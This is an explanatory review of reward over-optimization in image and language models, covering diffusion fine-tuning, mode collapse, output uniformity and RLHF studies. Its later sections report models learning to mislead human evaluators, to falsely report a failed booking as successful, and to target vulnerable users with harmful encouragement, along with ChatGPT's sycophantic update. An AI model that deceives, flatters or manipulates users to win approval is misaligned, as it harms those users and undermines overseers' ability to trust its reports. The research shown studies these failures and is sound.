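For an early step, $\partial x_0/\partial x_{t-1}$ is a product of many matrices, one for each later step, which can become enormous. The researchers therefore tried keeping only the terms for the last few steps. Even with only the final step's term, training changed how the whole picture formed, because every step uses the same parameters. A variant called DRaFT-LV adds noise to the finished picture, removes it, and repeats this to get a steadier gradient for the final step.

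### Speed and final reward

Both teams trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to score highly on an aesthetic predictor, a small model fitted to 176,000 human ratings of images, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 out of 10 after 50,000 scored images. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximized the same score more than 200 times faster. They used corrected DDPO results from Black and colleagues, whose original aesthetic reward had a bug. Both methods date from 2023, and both kinds of training have improved since.

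They also trained on HPSv2, an image reward model built from CLIP. The table shows average HPSv2 scores on its standard test prompts.

| Training | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 0.270 |
| DRaFT through all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| DRaFT through the last 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT through the last 5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT through the last step only | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |
| DRaFT-LV, trained on PickScore instead | 0.287 |

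The complete gradient gave the smallest gain of the runs trained on HPSv2. Beyond about 30 steps, it was nearly perpendicular to the final-step gradient, which worked well. In practice, therefore, "following the gradient" means following a convenient part of it. The benchmark has no DDPO result, so it doesn't show which method would eventually score higher.

### DRaFT's tests of over-optimization

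The last row of the table tests whether gains on one surrogate carry over to another. PickScore is a reward model fitted to web app users' comparisons of generated images. Training on PickScore raised HPSv2 by 0.0175, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. Some of the gain that did not carry over may be due to a difference in what the two models reward rather than exploitation, since HPSv2 favors more colorful, less photographic pictures. Both models also started from the same version of CLIP, so some of the gain that did carry over may be shared error.

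Clark and colleagues then trained on HPSv2, checked the results with PickScore, and compared three ways to limit the damage, which were stopping training early, adding a KL penalty, and scaling down what the model had learned. DRaFT uses LoRA, which leaves the original network's weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, so multiplying those matrices by 0.75, for example, moves the model part of the way back to where it started. Scaling preserved PickScore best for a given HPSv2 score. But they applied the KL penalty only to the last denoising step, and later experiments gave a mixed result.

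A more visible failure was the loss of variety. Under the aesthetic predictor, the pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical. The researchers randomly disabled parts of the predictor during training, but the pictures still collapsed into one kind, even with 95% disabled. They then added a reward for differences between pictures in the same batch, which increased variety but lowered aesthetic scores and produced overly stylized images. They concluded that the collapse points to deficiencies in the rewards.

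### Would a better reward prevent the collapse?

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that maximizing average reward leads a policy to produce a single picture, even if the scores are accurate. A policy's average reward is a weighted average of its pictures' scores, so it can't exceed the highest score. If one picture scores 8.00 and another 7.99, producing each half the time averages 7.995, and producing only the first averages 8.00. The policy with the highest average reward therefore always produces the top-scoring picture, however small its lead. Randomly disabling parts of the reward model doesn't prevent this, because averaging over the random choices gives another fixed reward with its own top picture.

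The mathematics is right, but it describes an ideal optimum under four assumptions:

- The policy can take any probability distribution at all. A real network can't, though Jena and colleagues saw severe collapse even when they trained only LoRA matrices.
- Training reaches the optimum. Most runs end well before that.
- The highest score belongs to one picture or a few. A reward that gave full marks to every picture that fits the prompt would not force a collapse, though it would not prevent one either.
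- Nothing penalizes departure from the starting model.

The last assumption matters most in practice. Suppose a starting model produces ten pictures equally often, and nine get the same score while the tenth scores 0.1 higher. Without a penalty, the best policy produces only the tenth picture. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, it produces that picture 23% of the time, and with a penalty of strength 0.02, it does so 94% of the time. The developer can therefore choose how much collapse to accept by setting the strength of the penalty.

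Jena and colleagues also use "reward hacking" to mean the loss of variety itself. That loss is a failure of the reward only because people usually want variety, which a score for one picture at a time can't express. So Clark and colleagues were right to call the reward deficient, but scoring individual pictures more accurately would not fix it. The aesthetic predictor is a particularly bad case because it doesn't use the prompt, so the policy that maximizes its score would produce the same picture for all 45 animals.

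Jena and colleagues trained two versions of Stable Diffusion with DRaFT on HPSv2 and PickScore. The trained models matched their prompts less well than the originals, as measured by CLIP, and often produced cartoonish pictures when prompts asked for photographs. LoRA scaling tended to preserve variety better than a KL penalty when the reward was PickScore, and worse when it was HPSv2. A KL penalty strength of 10 worked well for the larger model but ruined the smaller one, which did best at 0.1. Each value took another 32 GPU-hours to try.

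Their alternative uses the original model in the early denoising steps, which determine the composition, and gradually switches to the trained model for the later ones, which add detail. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, participants preferred its results to plain DRaFT's for both variety and quality.

### Collapse without gradients

The collapse argument doesn't depend on how the policy reaches the optimum, so it should apply equally to training that uses only scores. In *GARDO*, for example, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, which samples a group of pictures for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. One reward measured whether a text-reading program could read the words the prompt asked for. The other, GenEval, measured whether the picture contained the right objects in the right numbers,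 colors and positions. HPSv3 was not used in training, and the diversity figure is the average distance between embeddings of pictures for the same prompt.

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
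| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The middle three columns come from training on text accuracy and the last three from training on GenEval. HPSv3 is biased toward polished images, but three other measures of appeal also fell in both plain GRPO runs, and the pictures had noise and blurred backgrounds. The KL penalty prevented this but led to a lower training reward. The table doesn't show whether stopping the plain runs earlier would have worked as well.

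GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures that the training reward seems to overrate most, judging by their ranks under two other reward models. It also moves the reference point for the penalty as the policy improves, and gives good pictures more weight if they differ from the rest of their group. That weighting uses the same kind of embedding distance as the diversity column, so the diversity score of 25.0 is less independent of the training method than the HPSv3 scores are.

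Training on scores alone can also magnify trivial errors. GRPO normally divides each picture's lead over the group average by the group's standard deviation. If half a group scores 0.800 and half 0.801, the pictures get weights of −1 and +1, exactly as if the scores had been 0 and 1. He and colleagues found that leaving out this division raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 in the text task and cost only 0.01 in text accuracy. (Their run with a KL penalty leaves it out too.)

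Other researchers describe similar failures. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) reports repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns in diffusion models trained with reinforcement learning, and *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) is about the loss of variety. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) link reward hacking to continued training on the last denoising steps, where the picture has already settled. Some of this literature blames "reward backpropagation", which here means giving every denoising step the final score, as DDPO does, rather than differentiating the reward.

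In the closest parallel to DRaFT, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025, *ReDiF*) had a differentiable reward but chose not to differentiate it. They used PPO to train a fast diffusion model to imitate a slower one, rewarding similarity between the two models' image embeddings. The reward kept rising after image quality had leveled off, so they used a separate measure of quality to decide when to stop training. They explain that a policy can drift in any direction the embedding doesn't capture.

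### What the two families share

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many methods of both kinds estimate the same thing: at each denoising step, the direction in which to push the unfinished picture to raise its expected final reward. A mathematical result called Stein's identity connects them. If a step produces $m+\sigma\epsilon$, where $m$ is its mean and $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, then for a reward $r$

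$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(m+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r(m+\sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

The left side is the average score-function estimate, and the right side is the average pathwise estimate. With enough samples, a method that only reads the surrogate's score would move the policy in the same direction as a method that follows its gradient and uses the same noise.

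With a realistic number of samples, gradient methods and score-only methods are least reliable at different steps. Many gradient methods save computation at early steps by applying the reward to a prediction of the finished picture, but early predictions are blurry, which biases the gradients. Score-only methods avoid that bias but are noisy, especially at late steps. Lee and colleagues found that many gradient methods therefore concentrate on late steps, while the better score-only methods concentrate on early ones. This could affect the kind of damage as well as the speed, because late steps mostly determine texture and early steps determine composition.

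The researchers used this analysis to redesign methods from both families. One redesigned score-only method reached 0.97 on GenEval at an estimated fifth of its predecessor's training cost. The researchers say the changes don't eliminate reward hacking.

### A faster route or a different one?

Noise in the sampler protects against surrogate errors that vary on a finer scale than the noise itself. The earlier surrogate's error, $0.1\cos(100y)$, is small but has slopes as large as 10. If the policy's noise has a standard deviation of 1, these slopes average to practically zero, so neither kind of training would be misled in the long run. The average slope can reach 6 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 10 with no noise.

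DDPO must add noise at each sampling step because it works by adjusting the probabilities of those steps. DRaFT doesn't need this noise, and Clark and colleagues mostly used a sampler that adds none after the random start. This could expose DRaFT to finer errors in the surrogate. But they got similar results with a sampler that adds noise throughout, and different random starts also provide some averaging.

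The number of dimensions probably matters more. A color image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 dimensions. If the score changes linearly, a small step along the gradient raises it about 887 times as much as a typical random step of the same size changes it, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of dimensions. The true gap is smaller because a network can't adjust every pixel independently. Gradients are still both attractive and dangerous, because following them raises the score quickly whether the change improves the picture or exploits a flaw in the surrogate.

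Clark and colleagues deliberately demonstrated the second possibility. They trained Stable Diffusion so that a standard image classifier would label its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. The resulting animals mostly kept their own shapes but had catlike textures, which shows that training on the gradient had exploited the classifier's reliance on texture. They did not try the same task with scores alone, so the experiment can't show that sampling would have missed the flaw.

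In another task, both methods exploited much the same flaw. Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for being hard to compress into a small JPEG file, and DDPO learned to add fine noise and sharp edges. DRaFT, on a similar reward, also produced fine-grained texture, and when the researchers trained it too long, it drew an octopus with more than eight arms. The rewards differed because file size has no usable gradient. DRaFT's developers instead wrote a differentiable version of JPEG and rewarded a large difference between the picture and its compressed copy. Requiring a gradient can therefore mean replacing one surrogate with another before training begins.

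### What a fair test would hold constant

The two explanations predict different results. If gradients only reach the same policies faster, then policies trained either way should look equally good once they have the same surrogate score and the same KL divergence from the starting model. If gradients also lead to flaws that sampling rarely finds, the policy trained with gradients should look worse. A test therefore needs the same reward and starting model for both methods, a comparison at equal KL divergence, and a measure of quality that neither method optimized. Human judges would be best, and another reward model built from CLIP would be a weak check because it may share the first one's errors. Variety needs a separate measure, because judges who see one picture at a time can't tell whether a policy keeps producing the same picture.

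None of these studies reports the full comparison for a surrogate of human preference. Clark and colleagues compared the speed of DRaFT and DDPO without matching KL divergence. He and colleagues measured quality on rewards they had not optimized, but all their main runs used only scores. Lee and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence, but separately for each family. Tighkhorshid and colleagues argue for using only scores, partly because a pathwise gradient takes more memory. However, their main reward measures imitation of another model rather than human preference.

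Two papers offer methods that could be combined into a better test. *iADD* (2026) compares methods' diversity at a fixed reward and their reward at a fixed diversity, which avoids penalizing a method just for learning faster. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses reward gradients inside reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so a developer could apply the same penalty whether a method follows the surrogate's gradient or only reads its score.

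The evidence so far shows that following a surrogate's gradient can bring a policy to the point of failure much sooner than using only its scores, but not that it does more harm at the same distance from the starting model. The speed is itself a practical risk. If checking every 10,000 scored images was often enough for DDPO, a developer using a method 200 times faster would need to check about every 50 images.

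These results carry over to text only in part. The collapse argument applies in full, because a language model's average reward is also highest when it always gives the top-scoring reply. The comparison of gradients with scores carries over less well, because pathwise training on text usually relies on blends of tokens, which add a source of error that pictures don't have. In the experiments with EntRGi, the independent grade collapsed after more than four gradient steps, but that test had no score-only run at the same reward, so it can't separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of optimizing too hard. Methods such as Frost training, which score the actual text before accepting a change, rule out exploits that work only on blends, but they would still accept a real sentence that the surrogate overrates.

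## Does training on surrogates make outputs more uniform?

Image models trained on a single score often produce nearly the same picture. For language models, people make three separate claims about uniformity. One model may repeat itself, such as by telling everyone the same coffee joke. Different models may resemble each other, so that a second chatbot tells that joke too. And the range of values that models express may shrink, so that advice on whether to emigrate always favors independence, or always favors family. Evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for another, since a model could word every reply differently and still always take the same side. Models also learn to imitate good examples before preference training, which can narrow their output too, so surrogates may not be the only cause of uniformity.

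### How a single score concentrates probability

With no KL penalty, the best policy gives only the top-scoring answer. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, each answer's share is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the surrogate's score. Suppose a model knows three coffee jokes, and the surrogate scores jokes A and B at 1.0 and joke C at 1.2.

| Penalty strength | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
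|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 5% | 86% |
| 0.02 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

The penalty never changes which joke has the highest score, and C always gains the most relative to its starting probability. But at a strength of 1, A is still the most common joke because it started out six times as likely. Only answers that were equally likely at the start are guaranteed to end up with probabilities in the same order as their scores.

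A and B have equal scores, so A stays twice as common as B in every row. In theory, preference training doesn't narrow the choice between answers that the surrogate rates equally. If a model knows many good jokes and keeps telling one, the surrogate may score that joke slightly higher than the others, the starting policy may already have favored it, or training may not have reached the theoretical optimum.

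### Before and after preference training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means imitating example answers. They then trained it with PPO against a reward model fitted to OpenAI's human comparisons of summaries. Each version wrote 16 summaries per post for 500 posts.

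After PPO, the model's summaries of the same post varied much less in their word sequences and embeddings. A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. Tests on general instructions instead of summaries also showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures suit short outputs. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred the PPO model's summaries to the SFT model's.

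Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, variety across posts stayed the same or rose on the first two measures. The reward model alone therefore doesn't explain the loss across posts. But best-of-16 optimizes only lightly, with a KL divergence from the SFT model of at most about 1.8, and the comparison didn't control for how far each method moved the policy.

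Strengthening the KL penalty made the summaries of a given post less varied, the opposite of what the formula predicts. The formula describes an optimum, which a real PPO run may not reach. The penalty therefore doesn't reliably preserve variety.

Studies of newer models find that most of the loss happens earlier in training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examined Olmo 3, an open family of 7-billion-parameter models with a public checkpoint after every stage. The "Think" line imitated step-by-step reasoning from two other models. The "Instruct" line started from the imitation-trained Think model and then imitated a broader mix of sources. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) similarly measured diversity in poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3. Both studies measure diversity as the average distance between the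 embeddings of replies to the same prompt. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% |
| Tulu 3, poems | 46% | 24% |

Imitation removed more variety than DPO in all three cases. DPO still removed more than a third of the remaining variety from Instruct and Tulu 3. It removed little from Think, probably because the narrow imitation data had already removed most of the variety. A final stage of reinforcement learning, on rewards that a program can check, changed the Olmo figures by 5 points or less.

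Karouzos and colleagues also measured models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. These kept 93% of the base model's diversity, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make outputs uniform. But the reward hadn't pushed these models' stories toward any particular idea of quality, and the stories were no better than the base model's according to an LLM judge. The same judge preferred the stories of the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

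Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On one programming test, less than 10% of the drop in diversity remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. On a test that required following exact instructions, 83% remained, so most of the narrowing was among acceptable answers. Varied wording can also hide the loss. Think's stories had far more varied word sequences than the base model's, but their embedding diversity fell by 63%.

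A different measure shows the same timing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had models from each training stage of two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write very short stories, and measured how surprising each story was, token by token, to the other family's base model. Zephyr's stories became 25% less surprising after SFT and were still 24% less surprising after DPO. For OLMo-2 the figures were 9% and 7%. Preference training therefore did not make either family's stories more predictable than SFT already had.

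### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the loss to the labels. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favor typical text even when it is no better. The paper calls this typicality bias and models it by adding a term to the reward:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$$

The logarithm measures how typical the answer is, and $\alpha$ is how much raters care about that. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

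$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, and probability shifts from unlikely answers to likely ones. With an exponent of 2, for example, the two-to-one ratio between jokes A and B would become four to one. A surrogate that matched its raters perfectly would have the same effect, so this part of the loss comes from the raters' judgments, not from the surrogate.

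To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They measured typicality with two large base models and estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 and 0.65. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, a chance of about 59% instead of 50%.

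The effect is moderate, and some of it may not be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing is often predictable. The researchers checked four more datasets without controlling for quality. In OpenAI's summary comparisons, the preferred summary was the more typical one only 52 to 56% of the time, depending on the base model. The rate was 58 to 60% in another dataset, but GPT-4 labeled that one, so it doesn't measure what people prefer.

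The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, so their estimate of 0.57 must be divided by the answer's length. With the penalty of 0.05 that OpenAI used for summaries, the exponent for answers of 100 tokens is only about 1.11, which turns odds of two to one into 2.2 to one. Without the division, the exponent would be 12.4 and the odds about 5,400 to one. The effect can still be substantial, because whole answers usually differ in probability by much more than two to one. If one answer's tokens are on average 10% more probable than another's, the bias makes it about three times as likely as it would otherwise be.

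Typicality bias can't explain the variety that models lose during SFT, before they train on any preference labels. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting the bias in reward models to future work, so it is still unclear how much less variety models would lose after SFT if the labels were unbiased.

LLM judges could add their own bias toward predictable text, especially if the training that narrows a model's writing also narrows its judgment. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two model families. At every stage of training, each family judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other. When asked which story was better, the trained judges favored predictable stories hardly more than their base models did. The estimated increase was under one percentage point, and the data rule out more than about five points even for the pairs that differed most. The test used only ten writing prompts, so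 it could have missed a small shift. But when asked which text was more creative, trained judges could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order, and one of them chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.

### Do different models give the same answers?

The best-known evidence that different models write similar responses comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, the source of the experiment with 25 raters per answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared their embeddings. For a single model, the average similarity between responses to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and models from different companies shared whole phrases in advertising copy. The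 models' metaphors about time appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers need a better comparison. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so 0.8 looks more extreme than it should next to the similarity of about 0.11 between responses to unrelated prompts. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the unrelated pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

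Schaeffer and colleagues used responses from 43 of the original models to measure the similarity of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by grouping embeddings and by having a language model label each response. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original paper, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety.

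Some effect remains, since the original pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Some excess is inevitable, because any group of writers will sometimes have the same idea. Measuring how much is normal would require human answers to the same prompts, which neither team has. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

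The reanalysis also found less variety than the picture of two clusters suggested. Among the original models' responses, 90% used the river metaphor and only 3% used weaving. Among new responses from 15 more recent models, 81% used the river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics the team tried.

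*Artificial Hivemind* also measured more directly whether models resemble each other. The 50 most similar responses to a prompt, out of 1,250, came from about eight different models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the number would be one if every model had its own distinct answers, and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote a response. Since the count was about eight, the models' responses seem to overlap but remain distinguishable.

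The story experiment showed a similar mixture. During training, each family's stories became more typical of its own final model. Part of this change was a shift toward a general chatbot style that was also typical of the other family's trained model. But about two-thirds of the change in OLMo-2, and a little under half in Zephyr, was specific to the family. Training can therefore make a model's outputs more typical of that model without making them equally typical of others.

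Prompting recovers some of the variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and all five spread the embeddings out. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and many more responses became too hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues instead asked for several answers at once, each with a probability. For Tulu 3 after DPO, this raised the diversity of poems from 24% to about 67% of the base model's, and human raters found other models' poems, stories and jokes more varied with this method. When a model writes a list, its earlier answers are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. But it could list different poems only if preference training had not erased them.

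### A narrower range of values

Similar wording is weak evidence that answers express similar values. On questions about contested topics, Olmo 3 Think lost 78% of its embedding diversity, yet its answers to the same question still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. The Instruct model's answers no longer contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions came from a range of views or from incoherence.

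In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested values directly with questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers, one from each end of a cultural scale, such as individualism to collectivism. There were six scales, and they trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward each end of each one. They then tested which side a copy took by default and whether it could answer from the other side when told to.

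The copies soon took the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about areas of life left out of the training. With more training, they also became worse at giving the opposite view on request. A weaker KL penalty made this decline larger in both RLHF and DPO. The effects also appeared when the copies answered in their own words, although their ability to argue the other side declined later.

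Most failures behind the second loss occurred on questions where the copy could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view, and outright refusal explained little of the loss. Extra training on only that recognition task restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. A model can therefore have a one-sided default and still give a different view when users ask for one.

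These experiments show what one-sided labels can do, not what has happened to any deployed model. Almost all the runs used labels that unanimously favored one side, whereas real raters disagree. Imitation alone also produced both effects, so they aren't specific to surrogates.

### Separating the surrogate from the rest of training

The evidence is strongest for the first claim, that preference training makes a single model's outputs more repetitive than imitation alone does. But a drop in diversity during preference training could come from the raters' taste, from errors in the surrogate, or from maximizing any single score. Kirk and colleagues come closest to isolating the surrogate's effect. Their SFT and PPO models shared the same pretraining and imitation stage, and human labelers supplied the comparisons for the reward model. Even so, a policy trained directly on human scores might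 have lost just as much diversity.

The newer comparisons are less suited to this purpose. DPO has no separate reward model, and Olmo 3's preference pairs came from other models or from GPT's judgments instead of human raters. *Artificial Hivemind* measured finished models, and Jiang and colleagues say it remains unclear why they resemble each other. They suggest shared data sources or training on text written by other models as possible causes, and either could make models alike without any surrogate. The choice of measure also matters. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that imitation and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and the variety of its finished outputs.

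A cleaner test would train two copies of the same model, one on a surrogate and the other on the gold reward that the surrogate imitates, and compare the variety of their outputs at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Using a large reward model as the gold reward, as OpenAI did, would make this practical. If both copies lost the same amount of variety, a more accurate surrogate would not restore it.

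## Would training directly on people, outcomes or tools avoid the loss?

A developer might try to avoid losing part of human judgment by training without a surrogate. Score-function methods need only a number for each output, which could come from a person, from what happens after someone uses the output, or from a tool such as a set of software tests. Training this way would avoid errors the surrogate introduces, such as a bonus for goblins or a value carried over from a base model. Errors in the original signal would remain, and optimization would exploit them.

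### What it would cost to ask people

A person can judge whatever the policy has just written, even if it is unlike anything in a reward model's training data. But training needs a great many judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and paid them $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. At those rates, having people give the million scores in one of OpenAI's summarization runs would take 50,000 hours, or about three months for a hundred full-time evaluators, and cost $1.5 million to $3 million.

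Chatbot users judge answers for free when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but they have no guidelines and often no way to check the answer.

### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues studied whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at persuading people that it has done the task. They trained with automatic rewards and used people only to judge the results, so their study tests whether outputs that exploit a surrogate also persuade the people it imitates. If they do, replacing the surrogate with those people wouldn't solve the problem.

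One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for the choice. The reward came from either a general reward model fitted to chatbot users' preferences or one fitted to judgments of such arguments. The other task was to write a program, and the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest of its tests. Thirty-five people judged the answers and ten students judged the programs. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The table compares the judges' verdicts on outputs from before and after PPO training.

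| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same problems. After training, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read. Evaluators had to rely on tests they wrote themselves, and some wrong programs passed all of them. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

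The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the question-answering results. It reports that the training code cut each passage to about its first 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, this removed the information needed to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward models received no passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

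They repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two cases.

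Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real evaluators have no time to check long documents. This fairly describes some real supervision, but the original paper presented its setup as standard RLHF.

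The policy did mislead evaluators more often, but it could improve its arguments much more easily than its answers. The result is best read as a warning about tasks that are too hard for the policy to solve or for the reward to check. The programming result is stronger, although the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Even the critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

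### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a policy directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, without a reward model. Language models simulated the users, since experimenting on real people would have been expensive and ethically questionable. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training, talked to users about personal problems, booked travel, advised on risky decisions and answered political questions.

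Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking task, the tool failed but users could not see the failure, and they tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement.

The researchers had written many of these users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how common such users are. But even when only 2% of the users in the personal conversations would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behave badly with them, while behaving well with everyone else.

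An invented example shows why training favors this. Suppose the 2% approve of encouragement 90% of the time and good advice 30%, while the other 98% approve of encouragement 20% of the time and good advice 80%.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 21.4% |
| Encouragement only for the 2% | 80.2% |

Training favors the targeted policy, and a developer who watched average approval would see a small improvement. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on public tests for flattery and toxicity, so those tests didn't reveal the problem either.

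The countermeasures only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the data. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model stopped the false claims about bookings, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply. Without that information, the model can exploit weaknesses that most raters share but can't adapt its reply to a particular rater.

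### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

Real users had a similar experience a few months later. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic: it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had recognized the problem and added instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

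The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but says that users sometimes favor agreeable replies. The update also included changes involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI believes that all these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

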